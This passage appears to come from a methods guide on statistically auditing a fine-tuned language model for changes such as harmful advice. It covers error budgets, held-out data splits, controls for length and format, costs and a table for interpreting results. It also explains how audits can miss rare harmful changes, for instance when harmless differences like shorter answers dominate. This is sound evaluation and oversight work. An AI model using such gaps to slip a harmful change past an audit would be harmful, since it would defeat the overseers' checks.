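The explained share weights each behavior by how much it helps identify the model, not by how much it matters. In Kempf and colleagues' results for the Qwen model, the hypothesis about shorter answers applied to 82.6% of prompts and was right for 94.2% of those. With random guesses on the remaining prompts, it would identify the fine-tuned model's answer in 86.5% of pairs, while the hypothesis about harmful advice would do so in only 51.7%. Even compared with a perfect full-text classifier, length would explain 73% of the advantage over chance and harmful advice only 3.4%. An auditor who stopped once the explained share was high could therefore leave out the harmful advice, which is the finding that should block a release.

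### Why the overall test should not be a gate

Running the overall test first, and stopping if it finds nothing, protects against false alarms in the later tests when the two models are identical. In that case, a later test can raise a false alarm only if the overall test has already raised one, so the later tests need no error budget of their own. But fine-tuned models almost always differ from the original in some harmless way. The overall test then correctly detects a difference, which gives no protection against false claims about other behaviors.

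The gate can also miss a rare harmful behavior. Suppose the only change is harmful advice in 3.4% of answers, and the auditor has 2,000 responses from each model for testing. Even with a perfect classifier, the binomial accuracy test has 69% power at the 5% level, so the audit would stop too early 31% of the time. A kernel test has a similar weakness. A direct test of "gives harmful advice" would detect the change more than 99% of the time at the stricter 0.83% level, even if the judge misses 10% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of the others.

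When the overall test does reject, the hypothesis list can still omit the harmful difference because more obvious ones fill it. Writing the alignment hypotheses in advance solves both problems. It also saves data. No response influenced their wording, so the auditor can test them on every response in the audit, including those the proposer read. These hypotheses only cover changes that somebody thought of, so the auditor also uses exploratory hypotheses to look for changes that nobody expected.

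### Dividing the error budget

Suppose the auditor wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm when the two models are identical. One possible division is:

| Tests | Share of the budget |
|---|---|
| Overall test | 1% |
| Three alignment hypotheses | 2.5% |
| All exploratory hypotheses | 1.5% |

The chance of at least one false alarm is at most the sum of the shares. This bound also covers the exploratory hypotheses, for which the auditor uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a false discovery rate limit of 1.5%. If every hypothesis is false, any that the auditor accepts are false claims, so the false discovery rate equals the chance of accepting at least one.

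The overall test gets a small share of the allowed false-positive rate because it usually has more power than it needs on a fine-tuned model. The three alignment hypotheses get the largest share, 2.5%, because missing a real effect there is the most serious error. Dividing this equally gives each a level of 0.83%. Holm's method has slightly more power and keeps the same limit on false positives. It compares the smallest of the three p-values with 0.83%, the next with 1.25% and the last with 2.5%, stopping at the first one that exceeds its threshold.

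A limit of 1.5% is strict for exploratory work. An auditor who plans to recheck every finding could allow the usual 5%, which raises the total to 8.5%. The auditor should choose the limit before seeing any results.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs all the p-values at once, which is awkward if the proposer works in rounds. Pope and colleagues therefore use a second method, SAFFRON, while their pipeline is running. SAFFRON has an error budget, which it draws on for hypotheses that are probably false. It uses the number of large p-values so far to estimate how many of the tested hypotheses were false, and keeps adjusting the rejection threshold so that the estimated false discovery rate stays below the limit.

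### Keeping the data separate

Each step of the audit makes choices, and testing those choices on the data that suggested them inflates false alarms. If an auditor tests 100 worthless hypotheses with 400 judgments each, the best will have an AUC of about 0.57 by luck. That is as high as the weakest hypotheses that passed in Pope and colleagues' study of unlearning. The auditor can avoid this with three sets of prompts:

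| Data | Responses per model | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 1,000 (200 prompts, five times each) | Kernel test, prompt groups, training classifiers, writing hypotheses |
| Validation | 1,000 (one per prompt) | Testing the exploratory hypotheses |
| Final | 1,000 (one per prompt) | Measuring the explained share |

The kernel test can reuse the exploration data because the auditor chooses the kernel beforehand. A test based on a trained classifier needs the validation data. The auditor needs a separate final set to estimate the explained share, because the hypotheses were picked for their success on the validation data and reusing that data would inflate the estimate. For the alignment hypotheses, the simplest choice is to combine the validation and final sets, which gives the 2,000 responses per model assumed above.

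Auditors can easily break the rule by accident. If an auditor gives the proposer misclassified cases from the validation set, that set becomes exploration data, and the new hypotheses must be tested on fresh prompts. An auditor who rewrites the judge's instructions after seeing which hypotheses failed also needs fresh prompts, for the same reason.

### Checking whether length or format explains a finding

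A hypothesis about harm can pass the test because fine-tuning changed something more ordinary, such as answer length. Suppose the judge flags 10% of short answers and 2% of long ones, whichever model wrote them, perhaps because short answers contain fewer warnings. If 90% of the fine-tuned model's answers are short and 10% of the original's are, the judge flags 9.2% of the fine-tuned model's answers and 2.8% of the original's. The gap of 6.4 percentage points comes entirely from length.

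To check for this, the auditor sorts the responses into narrow ranges of length, compares the two models within each range, and averages the differences. In this example, the average is zero. To get a p-value, the auditor shuffles the model labels only within each range. The same method works for headings, lists or tables. With many features, a regression is more practical. Movva and colleagues used one to check whether their hypotheses about congressional speeches captured anything beyond the use of 300 known partisan phrases. When the researchers added counts of those phrases to the regression, 28 of 33 hypotheses remained significant.

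Matching works only if the two models' responses overlap in length. The Qwen models' answers average 68 and 496 tokens, so few would have a match. The auditor could instead ask the original model for answers of about 70 tokens and see how many are harmful. Kempf and colleagues' results suggest that their judge did not simply treat shorter answers as more harmful. It judged the fine-tuned model's answer shorter on about 390 of 500 prompts, but more harmful on only 17.

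A difference that disappears after matching can still be harmful. If fine-tuning taught the model to leave out safety warnings, its answers would be shorter as a result, and matching on length would remove part of the effect the auditor is looking for. Matching shows whether the models differ beyond length, but the auditor has to read the flagged answers to decide whether they could hurt someone.

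### What the audit costs

Gao and colleagues paid less than $1 per audit, with 250 short responses from each service. Pope and colleagues paid about $0.09 per hypothesis, including 120 to 400 judgments. Their token counts and prices imply that writing one hypothesis cost about four cents and that 1,000 judgments cost about eight cents. An auditor could therefore buy 500 judgments for the price of one more hypothesis, so it makes sense to judge many more responses than they did. At their prices, the audit described here would cost roughly:

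| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Two kernel tests with 1,000 responses per sample, one of them a self-comparison | Under $8 |
| Writing 100 hypotheses | $5 |
| Judging each of them on 2,000 validation responses | $16 |
| Judging three alignment hypotheses on 4,000 responses | $1 |
| Scoring 20 validated hypotheses on 4,000 responses to measure the explained share | $6 |

The total is under $40. Repeating the writing and judging on two batches from the original model would add about $21. These figures exclude the cost of generating the validation and final responses and are based on answers of about 100 tokens. Answers of 500 tokens would raise the judging costs by about half.

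HypotheSAEs is a cheaper way to propose hypotheses from a large collection of texts because it selects features before using a language model to describe them. It cost $1.29 on congressional speeches. Two methods that use a language model to check hypotheses against the training texts cost $11.02 and $69.92, even though they used less of the data.

Reading the flagged responses is likely to take more time than any of this. In the harmful-advice example, the judge would flag about 40 of the original model's 2,000 responses and 100 of the fine-tuned model's. At a minute each, a person would need more than two hours to check them, preferably without knowing which model wrote each one.

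### Reading the results together

Kempf and colleagues warn that the methods they studied have not been stress-tested enough to serve as standalone safety audits, and that people should verify high-impact hypotheses by hand. Auditors who combine methods still need to do this, but they can use the pattern of results to decide where to look next.

| Overall test | Descriptions | Conclusion | Next step |
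|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects when comparing the original with itself | Any | The setup is faulty | Fix the settings or data split and start again |
| Rejects | Some pass, and the explained share is high | The list covers most of what the classifier can detect on these prompts, but may omit rare behaviors | Test important clauses separately |
| Rejects | Some pass, and the share is low | The descriptions are incomplete | Give the proposer cases that only the full-text classifier gets right |
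| Rejects | None pass | The models differ, but the change is diffuse, too rare for the validation set, or missing from the list | Check length and format, then use the models' weights if available |
| Does not reject | An exploratory hypothesis passes | There may be a narrow change that the overall test was too weak to detect | Repeat the test on new prompts |
| Either result | An alignment hypothesis passes | Fine-tuning may have caused a harmful change | Match on length and format, read the flagged responses, and write targeted prompts |
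| Does not reject | None pass | Any difference on these prompts is probably too small or rare for the audit to detect | Report the smallest detectable change, and try other prompts |

The smallest detectable change depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. Suppose each model gives 2,000 responses, the significance level is 0.83%, and the original model never gives harmful advice. With a perfect judge, the test would have 80% power if about 0.45% of the fine-tuned model's answers contained harmful advice. With the imperfect judge described above, that rate would have to be about 1.9% for the same power.
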